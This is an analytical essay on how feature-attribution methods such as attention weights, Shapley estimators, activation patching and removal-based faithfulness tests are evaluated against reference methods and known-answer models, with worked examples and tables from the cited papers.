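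The original experiments did establish the narrower point that attention in the BiLSTMs was a poor guide to how much deleting a word would change the output. Many people read a high attention weight as a sign that deleting that word would change the output more than deleting a word with a low weight. Leave-one-out measures this effect directly, so it needs no further proof of faithfulness for testing this claim. On 20 Newsgroups, the weights put only 52–57% of word pairs in the same order as leave-one-out, barely better than chance, although many of those pairs may involve words that hardly affect the output.

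Attention could still describe something else about a model, such as which hidden states the model uses, and leave-one-out scores for words can't rule that out. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, dispute the formal arguments against attention and report that one component, which they call efficient attention, is minimally necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. This claim concerns what the weights do inside the model, so researchers can test it without comparing the weights with another method's scores.

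## When is one attribution method a proper reference for another?

Leave-one-out was a sound reference for attention weights when the claim under test was about the effect of deleting a word. A reference is also sound when the candidate method tries to compute the same quantity faster. For example, exact Shapley values can take 2ⁿ runs of the model for n features, so anyone who estimates them from a few hundred runs should check the estimates against exact values wherever those are feasible to compute.

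Such a comparison tests the calculation. It doesn't test whether the target quantity was the right thing to calculate. Let A be the candidate's scores, Q the exact target quantity, and T the scores that would make the explanation's claim about the model true. Then

distance(A, T) ≤ distance(A, Q) + distance(Q, T)

because a detour through Q can't be shorter than the direct route from A to T. The distance from A to Q is estimation error, and more computing time usually shrinks it. The distance from Q to T depends on definitions, so computing time makes no difference to it. If an explanation claims only to report Q, then T and Q are the same list and a comparison with exact values settles the matter. If it claims more than that, even a perfect estimator can be far from the truth.

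### Checking an estimator

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses regression, draws random sets of features, runs the model with only those features present, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The probability of drawing a set S is proportional to

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, any particular set of one is 70 times as likely as any particular set of five. The linear model must also match the real one exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Using every set instead of a sample would give the exact Shapley values for the chosen rule about absent features.

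Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using only three of a hundred. They repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values accurately with fewer runs of the model than an older sampling method did. LIME's scores sometimes differed considerably from the Shapley values, and more sampling would not have removed the difference, because LIME computes a different quantity.

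Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's scores converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They also estimated the scores for one prediction about a person's income 250 times and split the error into bias, which would remain after averaging many runs, and variance, the scatter between runs. Nearly all the error was variance. For a modified, unbiased version, they showed that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error.

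The "true" values in this experiment came from a long sampling run. The proof establishes what such a run converges to, and the scatter shows roughly how close this one came, so the reference's error is roughly known even though the comparison may look circular. Occlusion had no such error estimate when the Grad-CAM paper used it as a standard of faithfulness. A bug in the code could still affect both the short and the long run, so it is worth calculating a few small cases exactly.

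Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a neural network to produce Shapley values in a single step. Training doesn't require any known Shapley values. It repeatedly picks a random input and a random set S, and penalises the network by

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ )²

where v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S present, v(∅) is its output with none, and φᵢ is the network's score for feature i. With S drawn in the same proportions as in KernelSHAP and the scores forced to add up correctly, the network with the lowest possible average penalty outputs exact Shapley values.

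A real network won't reach that minimum, so Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's scores with those from KernelSHAP run to convergence. On news, census and bankruptcy data, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200–2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200–500. On bank marketing data, they repeated the test with three rules for absent features, each with its own reference values. FastSHAP did well with all three, so the test evidently can't show which rule describes the model best. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains a network in a related way, on noisy estimates that take little computing, and reports errors similar to FastSHAP's for the same total amount of computing.

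A more recent estimator comes from Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. It fits a simpler function g to the sampled values of v, calculates g's Shapley values exactly, and uses sampling only to estimate the correction:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The better g fits, the less sampling noise remains. In Tree MSR, g is a collection of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Witter and colleagues tested it on eight datasets. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they explained a neural network and computed the exact values by trying every set of features. For the others, they explained a random forest, which is also made of decision trees, and used an exact algorithm for trees. Each estimator could run the model 40 times per feature.

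| Estimator | Average relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.000135 | 1.2% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000457 | 2.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000876 | 3.0% |
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |

The right-hand column roughly shows the size of the error relative to the whole list of exact scores. The results on the large datasets may overstate Tree MSR's accuracy, since it was using trees to approximate tree models. But it also had about one-thirtieth of Leverage SHAP's error on the small census dataset, where the model was a neural network. With very few runs of the model, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

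These comparisons need a separate reference for each definition of the Shapley value. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained fast estimators for each of eight definitions and checked them against long KernelSHAP runs for the same definition. The estimator's top feature matched the reference's 90% of the time when absent features were set to zero, 63% when they were averaged given the features present, and 53% for a definition that searches for inputs with a different outcome. The researchers conclude that the differences they observed between definitions reflect the definitions and not poor approximation. That conclusion is reasonable for the zero baseline but hard to accept for the last two, where the estimator's top feature often differed from the reference's.

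### Patching inside a language model

Fast and slow methods can be paired in the same way inside a language model, with the model's internal components as the features. Activation patching uses two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but swaps in one component's activation (the numbers it passes on) from the second. The component's effect is how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". This is leave-one-out for a component, and it takes a separate run for each of a large model's many components.

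Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and m is the output being measured, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Attribution patching gets its activations from two ordinary runs and all its gradients from one backward pass. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a component sets an attention score s, and the only competing position has a score of 0, so that the attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If patching moves s from 10 to −10, the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But at s = 10 the weight has levelled off and its gradient is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0009.

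Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) checked attribution patching against activation patching and found that attribution patching could miss important components, both for this reason and when a component's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancelled. They made two changes to address these failures, one of which recalculates the attention weights after the patch. The new version matched activation patching more closely.

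Activation patching was the right reference here because its result is exactly what attribution patching approximates. But the comparison can't show what activation patching misses. If two components each supply "Paris" and either is enough, activation patching gives both a score of zero, as any form of leave-one-out would, and so would a perfect approximation of it.

### A feature the model never reads

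Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both average zero. How much credit should x₂ get when both features equal 4?

One rule breaks the correlation between the features. When x₁ is absent, it takes its average over the data, whatever x₂ is. The other rule uses conditional expectations: if x₂ is known to be 4, then x₁ must also be 4. The values of v for each set are:

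| Features present | Correlation broken | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

With the correlation broken, x₁ adds 4 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything. The Shapley values are (4, 0), or (x₁, 0) in general. With conditional expectations, whichever feature comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (2, 2), or (x₁/2, x₁/2).

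An estimator that returns (2, 2) has no estimation error under the conditional definition. But if the scores are meant to show which inputs the model uses, the correct list is (4, 0), and the estimator is off by a Euclidean distance of √8, or 71% of the norm of (4, 0). The best and worst estimators in the comparison by Witter and colleagues differed by less than three percentage points, so for this purpose, choosing the right quantity to estimate would matter much more than estimating it accurately.

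You can't always tell a method's target from its name. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's original definition uses conditional expectations, while its algorithm samples absent features independently of the present ones. On this example, the algorithm will approach (4, 0) rather than the definition's (2, 2), however long it runs. Covert and Lee avoid this confusion by defining the target to match the algorithm, so their convergence proof applies to that version.

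FastSHAP has a similar gap. Its default rule uses a surrogate, a second network trained to predict the model's output from partly hidden inputs. A perfect surrogate would return the conditional expectation. The KernelSHAP runs used as the reference relied on the same surrogate, so if the surrogate is poor, both sets of scores inherit its errors and the comparison can't detect them.

The two answers for x₂ differ because they define "the model" differently. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on every row of this data. Breaking the correlation also evaluates them on rows where the features differ, so their scores are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) respectively. Conditional expectations give (2, 2) for all three. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the supply of x₂ failed needs the method that distinguishes the three functions.

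Sundararajan and Najmi argue against the conditional version on similar grounds. If an auditor requires a model to ignore some feature, and the model does, a non-zero score for that feature could wrongly suggest that the model broke the rule. The usual axioms guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, but they don't prevent this problem, because with conditional expectations x₂ contributes to v even though f never uses it.

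The case for the conditional version is strongest when one feature stands in for another. A lender's model might use an applicant's postcode but not ethnicity, yet still treat ethnic groups very differently because they live in different places. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who want an explanation to reveal such indirect influence, and conditional expectations can reveal it. Jethani and colleagues defend their default rule as showing how the model depends on the information in a feature, rather than how it depends on the feature algebraically. This is legitimate to measure, but it describes the model and the data together.

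Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional expectations require a model of how all the features are related, while breaking the correlations brings back the problem of unnatural inputs. For example, if a table's third column is the product of the first two, hiding only that column means running the model being explained on rows where the third column doesn't equal that product.

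They also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use causal knowledge by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In our example, this gives (4, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 4) if x₂ causes x₁. The second result gives all the credit to the feature that the model never uses. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. For somebody studying the causes of the outcome, (0, 4) could be the right answer, but it is the worst of the three as a description of the model's calculation.

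### Does logic provide an independent standard?

Marques-Silva and several co-authors, including Létoffé and Huang, have a different criticism of SHAP, based on logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They object that exact SHAP scores can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

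For example, a car park always charges drivers with a permit €1. Drivers without one pay €4 on weekdays and nothing at weekends. Half of all drivers have permits, half of all visits are at weekends, and the two are independent. A driver with a permit parks on a Saturday and pays €1. The permit is relevant because it guarantees that price on its own. The weekend is irrelevant because it doesn't guarantee the price on its own and adds nothing to the permit's guarantee.

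The average price over all visits is €1.50. Learning about the permit first lowers the expected price to €1, a change of −€0.50. Learning about it second, when the weekend has already lowered the expected price to €0.50, raises it to €1, a change of +€0.50. These changes average to zero, which is the permit's Shapley value. The weekend lowers the expected price by €1 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so SHAP attributes the whole €0.50 reduction from the average to the weekend, even though the weekend makes no difference to this driver.

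A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores are correct for what they measure. They divide the €0.50 difference between this driver's price and the average price among the features, and the weekend does lower the average. The permit scores zero because two real effects cancel, not because it had no influence. Breaking the correlations would not change the scores, since the features are already independent. Doing so would guarantee a zero for any feature the model doesn't use, but the car park's pricing does use the day of the week.

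I would base the distinction on how people use the scores. It is wrong to read the −€0.50 as "the weekend made this driver's parking cheaper", because the driver would have paid €1 on a Tuesday too. We can prove this by logic, without another attribution method, so the criticism isn't circular. But it refutes only that reading of the score, and the Shapley calculation is still correct.

Logical relevance also depends on which inputs count as possible. In the earlier example, where x₂ always equals x₁, only x₁ is relevant if every combination of values counts. If only combinations that occur in the data count, fixing x₂ also fixes x₁, so either feature is sufficient and both are relevant. The two versions of the Shapley value differ in this same choice.

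Relevance is also binary, so it can't rank the relevant features. For example, if features are either 0 or 1, all three features in max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ are relevant at (1, 1, 1). A feature can also be relevant because of a single combination of values that hardly ever occurs. Logical relevance is therefore best understood as another definition of importance, though an unusually clear one.

The repaired SHAP scores that Létoffé and colleagues propose combine the two approaches. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the price and 0 when they don't, the permit scores 1 and the weekend scores 0. A fast estimator of these scores would need to be graded against their exact values rather than against ordinary SHAP scores.

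### "Approximates X"

After a successful comparison with exact values, a paper can say that its method "approximates X", as long as it specifies X. For a Shapley estimator, that means stating the rule for absent features, the baseline or background data, the kind of model, the number of runs and the size of the error. For attribution patching, X is the effect of activation patching between particular prompts. The comparison provides no evidence that the method "is faithful", which is a further claim about the distance from Q to T.

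Even a claim that one method approximates another needs a reference that somebody has computed. Jethani and colleagues had one for tabular data, but they say that true Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images. For images, they hid or revealed parts of each picture in order of importance and measured how often the classifier kept its original answer. Their conclusion that FastSHAP gives "more accurate image explanations" than popular gradient-based methods is based on that test, not on a comparison with Shapley values.

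## Do feature-removal tests avoid the problem?

The usual alternative to grading one attribution method against another is to change the input and measure how the model's output changes, as Jethani and colleagues did for images. This requires no reference scores, only the assumption that removing the features a method has correctly identified as important should change the output a lot.

### How the tests work

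A removal test first sorts the features from the highest score to the lowest. Let x₋ₖ be the input with the top k features removed. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues devised for image classifiers, averages the fall in output as more features go:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x) − f(x₋ₖ) ]

Here f is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, and L is the number of removal steps. A higher value is better, because it means the output fell early. Samek and colleagues "removed" squares of 9 × 9 pixels by filling them with random values. Other researchers plot the output itself and measure the area under that curve (AUC), where lower is better.

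DeYoung and colleagues introduced a pair of tests for text. If R is the set of words that an explanation picks out, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the important words should change the output a lot. Sufficiency should be low, since those words alone should nearly restore the output. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average both over every size of R, from no words to all of them. Averaged this way, comprehensiveness becomes AOPC for the whole list.

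All of these tests use only the order of the features. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses the sizes of the scores:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input, and φᵢ is the score of feature i per unit of change. The sum is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. An infidelity of zero means the predicted and actual falls were equal for every change.

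For the earlier model f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ at (1, 0.9, 1), with a baseline of zero, leave-one-out ranks x₃ first, then x₁, then x₂. Removing the features in that order lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.0, then 0.9, then 0. The total drops after removing zero, one, two and three features are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4, so the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.575.

| Method | Order | Fall after removing the top feature (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
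|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.45 |

Each method outperforms the others on one test, and no other order of the features would do better on that test. All three attributions are calculated correctly for the same function.

### Every test has a method that wins it

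Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. AOPC scores a set of features by removing them and recording the change in the model's output. If the set is a single word and the test deletes it, the result is that word's leave-one-out score. On this view, a removal test measures how similar the candidate method is to another attribution method, and the result depends on how the test removes features.

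They demonstrated this on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, with a BERT classifier that was 86.4% accurate. They compared three methods that remove words in different ways. Leave-one-out deletes the word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely in that position and averages over them. HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing everything else with a padding symbol. The tests altered words in the same three ways.

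| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words, AOPC (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words, AUC (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words, AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Pads unimportant words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
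| Pads unimportant words, AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method scores best when the test alters words the way the method does. The top-scoring method is always the same whether the curve is summarised by AOPC or AUC.

The evidence from HEDGE is weaker than the rest. Unlike the other tests, the last two use padding. They also alter the unimportant words, which makes them closer to sufficiency tests. Either difference could have produced HEDGE's win. The HEDGE paper had used the deletion test with AOPC, on which HEDGE came last here, so researchers evidently don't always choose the test that suits their method.

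On some feature-removal tests, one can prove that no method beats leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah consider a test that removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the prediction flips. Leave-one-out picks the word whose deletion most lowers the model's output for the predicted class, so no method can do better in a two-class model. Another test measures the rank correlation between a method's scores and the fall in output when each word is deleted alone. Leave-one-out scores are those falls, so their correlation is exactly 1. The Grad-CAM paper runs this test with image patches instead of words as a comparison with occlusion, so the same calculation can be presented as a removal test or as a comparison with a reference method.

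None of the standard methods is guaranteed to win on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so Zhou and Shah searched for the winning order directly. Their search tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial orders, extends each by one word, and repeats until it has ranked the whole sentence. They ran it on a sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
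|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

They ask why anyone would use a method other than the search if these two numbers measure the quality of an explanation. One possible reason is that a method tuned to a test will exploit its quirks and do badly on other tests. They looked for this and mostly didn't find it. The search also did well on average on several other metrics, and was competitive on tests where the right answer was known.

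Zhou and Shah describe a "duality" between definitions and evaluations. One can define a method that wins any given test, and one can also define a test that any given method wins, most simply by measuring how close other methods' scores come to its own. Researchers use this second kind of test when they grade a candidate against a reference method.

Infidelity has the same property. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the random changes are tiny changes to one feature at a time, the scores that minimize infidelity are the gradient. If the changes remove one feature at a time, the best scores multiplied by the input are the leave-one-out scores. If they remove sets of features in the proportions that KernelSHAP uses, the best scores multiplied by the input are the Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula covers many methods, but it also means that the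 choice of changes determines which method scores best. For max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), when the test removes single features, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley value has 0.17. When the test removes each of the seven possible sets equally often, leave-one-out has 0.29 and the Shapley value has 0.14.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, give the argument a general form. Suppose a test generates altered inputs n around x and checks how well the scores φ predict the model's output on them. Then define a new attribution method as whatever scores minimise the test's penalty:

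φ*(x) = the φ that minimises Σₙ F( f(n), f(x) + φ·(n − x) )

F measures the mismatch between the actual output and the predicted one. No method can beat φ* on this test. With squared errors and random noise, φ* is a form of LIME. As the noise approaches zero, φ* becomes the gradient, and with a suitable choice of switched-off features it becomes SHAP. This kind of test therefore favours methods built the same way.

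Rawal and colleagues extend the conclusion to the "prediction gap on important features", or PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked features and averages how much the output changes. This extension is less well supported, because PGI uses only the ranking and fits no linear prediction. Zhou and Shah's argument applies better to PGI, since a search could find the ranking with the largest gap.

### When the model misleads the test

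A test that resembles a method may also share its errors. Rawal and colleagues checked this with the disguised classifiers of Slack and colleagues, which use a sensitive attribute to classify real records and a harmless decoy to classify artificial-looking ones. Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, and each named one feature as the most important. A sound test should score the explanation that names the sensitive attribute higher than those that name a decoy.

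PGI got this wrong for 3 of the 10 disguised models. Its companion PGU, which adds noise to the features rated unimportant in the explanation and tests whether the prediction changes little, got it wrong for 7. In one model for German credit data, PGI was 0.148 for the decoy and 0.032 for the sensitive attribute.

The count overstates how well PGI did. In two of the cases it passed, both on the COMPAS data, explanations naming a feature that was neither sensitive nor a decoy scored more than ten times as high as the correct explanation (0.067 and 0.075, against 0.006). This is probably because adding noise to almost any feature makes a record look artificial, which switches the classifier to its harmless rule and changes the output.

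Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that never runs the model on an artificial input. For each record, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest, and ignore all the others.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are nearest to this one on those features.
3. Predict the model's output for this record from its outputs for those k neighbours.

The score is the share of records for which the prediction is right. On the ten disguised models, AXE scored the sensitive attribute between 0.955 and 1 and the decoys between 0.680 and 0.765, with no failures. These conditions were favourable, though, because each classifier's output on real records depended on one feature, and that feature alone was bound to predict the output almost perfectly.

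AXE does worse when a feature predicts the output without causing it. Rawal and colleagues illustrate their method with four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For a point in the first cluster, naming x₁ scores about 1 and naming x₂ about 0.5, as it should. But if the data contained only the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the point's nearest neighbours on x₂ would all share its output, and naming x₂ would also score about 1, although the model never uses x₂.

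A feature that the model ignores can even score higher than the features it uses. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. The data also has a third column containing their sum, which the model ignores. With n = 1, an explanation that names the third column scores close to 1, while one that names x₁ scores about 0.75. An auditor who relied on AXE would wrongly conclude that the model depends mainly on the third column.

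This follows from one of the principles behind AXE, that a metric shouldn't change when the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes. A metric that satisfies this principle can't distinguish two models that agree on every realistic record, even if one uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. PGI with enough noise could distinguish them, but its result would then depend on how the models behave on unrealistic inputs.

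Rawal and colleagues would probably accept this trade-off. They cite user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict what a model would do, and AXE directly tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's output. AXE is still not neutral between methods, because a method that searched for the features whose neighbours best predict the output would score highest by construction.

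### What a removal test can show

A removal test has an important advantage over comparison with a reference method because it measures how the model responds to an actual change. If someone claims that deleting the words picked by one method lowers the model's confidence more than deleting the words picked by another, running the model on both versions shows whether that is true for that input. In the SST-2 experiment, deleting the words that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 54 percentage points on average, against 48 for Marg. This result describes the classifier's behavior and doesn't depend on whether leave-one-out is "faithful".

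Marg's win under replacement is another such fact, and the two are compatible. Leave-one-out is the better choice for finding out what happens when words are deleted, and Marg for finding out what happens when other likely words replace them. Both methods also beat HEDGE in all four tests that altered the important words, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on whether words are deleted or replaced.

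Ju and colleagues also overstate their case when they say these tests measure similarity to an attribution method instead of faithfulness. Zhou and Shah's test deleted words, as leave-one-out does, yet leave-one-out scored worse than LIME and SHAP. On comprehensiveness, it also scored slightly below integrated gradients, which deletes nothing. A likely reason is that leave-one-out undervalues words that duplicate one another, such as the adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", while the test deletes many words together.

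A change in the output after removing certain features does not show that those are the important features. Hsieh and colleagues showed that the tests miss any feature that already equals its replacement value. Deleting a fifth of a review's words also creates an unnatural input. Retraining the model on altered inputs reduces the second problem but means testing a different model.

### Why the tests disagree

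In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three metrics on models for tabular data and found little consensus between their rankings. If all removal tests measured the same thing, they should roughly agree on which explanations are best.

In a controlled check, they also took correct explanations (each feature's value times its coefficient) for a logistic regression on synthetic data and shuffled a growing share of them between records. A good metric should fall steadily as more explanations are matched to the wrong input. A metric based on removing features in order did, but PGI did not. PGI also depended heavily on how many features it perturbed. On a dataset of spam emails, they compared versions of integrated gradients with different baselines. One baseline ranked first when PGI perturbed up to 11 features, a second from 12 to 41,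 and a third above 41.

The remaining metric scored each set of explanations by its average distance from the sets that other methods produced, so it was a new form of Zhang and colleagues' mutual verification. Its score barely changed until half of the explanations were wrong. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the methods under comparison are poor, the method that scores best will probably be poor too.

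In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods for images, using six convolutional networks and four datasets. They removed either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. The rankings often differed sharply when the network, the dataset or the order of removal changed, but they stayed very consistent between snapshots of one network from different stages of training. Random noise in the tests would have disturbed those rankings too, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

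Duan and colleagues respond by pooling the results into a single ranking. They take the share p of settings in which one method beats another and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), so a method that wins in 15 of 20 settings leads by log 3, about 1.1. The ranking is a sensible guide for someone who must pick a method before seeing the network, but it can't show which method is best for the network they end up with. The pooled score also mixes tests that measure different things.

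Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain the disagreement by breaking each criterion into three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

Comprehensiveness, for instance, removes the chosen features and counts a fall in the output as favourable. Sufficiency removes all the other features and counts a high output as favourable. Infidelity makes random changes, counts accurate predictions as favourable, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

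They then prove that the three criteria can reverse one another's rankings. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Infidelity uses these single removals, while the other two criteria use each explanation's top two features.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
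|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The leave-one-out scores in the first row are perfect by infidelity but the worst of the three by both other criteria. The model isn't exotic, since switching on a feature never lowers its output.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement. Everybody agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of features doesn't specify what it claims. It could mean that the model needs these features, that they are enough on their own, or that the scores predict the effect of changing each feature. The criteria test different claims, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree. A company could then pick whichever claim makes its explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues respond that the choice must be justified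 by the explanation's purpose, and they try this out on a real proposal.

### The reasons for a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when the decision comes from a complex model, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved customer. It uses the baseline Shapley value to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice to the applicant lists the k factors with the largest shares.

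Shanklin and colleagues work out what evaluation this procedure would be optimal for. Let N be the set of k factors in a notice and s the model's predicted risk of default, measured in log-odds. Pick a random set D of factors, replace them with the approved customer's values, and record how far s falls. The score of the notice is

correlation over D between s(x) − s(x with D replaced) and |N ∩ D|/k

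where |N ∩ D|/k is the fraction of the notice's factors that the change replaced. The sets D occur in the same proportions as in KernelSHAP. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a given length, this correlation ranks them exactly as the average Shapley value of their factors does.

Although the formula looks like an ordinary removal test, it is the bank's own Shapley calculation in another form. The test involves changing the application, observing the model, and giving higher marks to notices whose factors go with large falls in risk. The bank's procedure therefore always gets the highest possible mark, so a high mark would be no evidence that Shapley values are the right way to choose reasons.

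They give an example in which the choice matters. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3, and a large number of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons will list missed payments and inquiries.

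| Two reasons on the notice | Total Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use, missed payments | 5 | **7** |

The second notice scores best on leave-one-out, because correcting either of its factors alone lowers the log-odds by 4, although this counts the same joint effect twice. The third scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting its factors removes both the joint effect and the effect of missed payments (replacing heavy credit use with short history would give the same score). The bank's notice scores best on sufficiency, because missed payments and inquiries by themselves account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5.

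These notices are meant partly to let applicants correct mistakes in their records and improve their chances. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the bank's notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, though fixing it would help more than fixing either of the listed factors. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the Shapley ranking, but they don't propose leave-one-out as a general rule, because it assigns no importance to either of two bad factors when either alone would trigger a penalty.

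There are firmer grounds here for choosing the comparison profile. The notice has to explain why the application failed, and one method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This favours a profile close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a customer at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every variable, who is likely to be well above the threshold. With that profile, the notice could list a factor because the applicant falls short of an excellent customer, even if they already match the people who only just qualify.

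## Can models with known answers serve as the reference?

Removal tests don't use a known correct answer. Some researchers have tried to supply one by building a model whose workings they know in advance, then checking whether attribution methods recover those workings. This reference doesn't come from another attribution method, but it is only as good as the builders' knowledge of what the model does, which depends on how they build it.

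### Weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, skipped training altogether and wrote a network's weights themselves. The network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and names the colour with the most pixels. It has a detector for each colour, made of ReLUs. In one colour channel, such as red, the detector for the value N is

I(x) = ReLU( J(x, N − 1) − J(x, N) ), where J(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

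J goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from i to i + 1, so N is the only whole number for which the detector outputs 1. The network adds the results for red, green and blue, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which leaves 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, roughly half as many as a small standard image network.

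Because the weights are known, we can be sure that patch pixels affect the counts and background pixels don't. The reference also marks all patch pixels as equally relevant, with a plus for the colour being explained and a minus for the others. That is right for the counts, but the network then converts the counts into probabilities. Suppose three colours have 10, 9 and 5 pixels. Removing a pixel of the second colour raises the first colour's probability by 0.148, while removing a pixel of the third raises it by only 0.002. Those two pixels shouldn't get equal marks if the scores are meant to explain the probability, so someone has to decide what the scores express even when the weights are set by hand.

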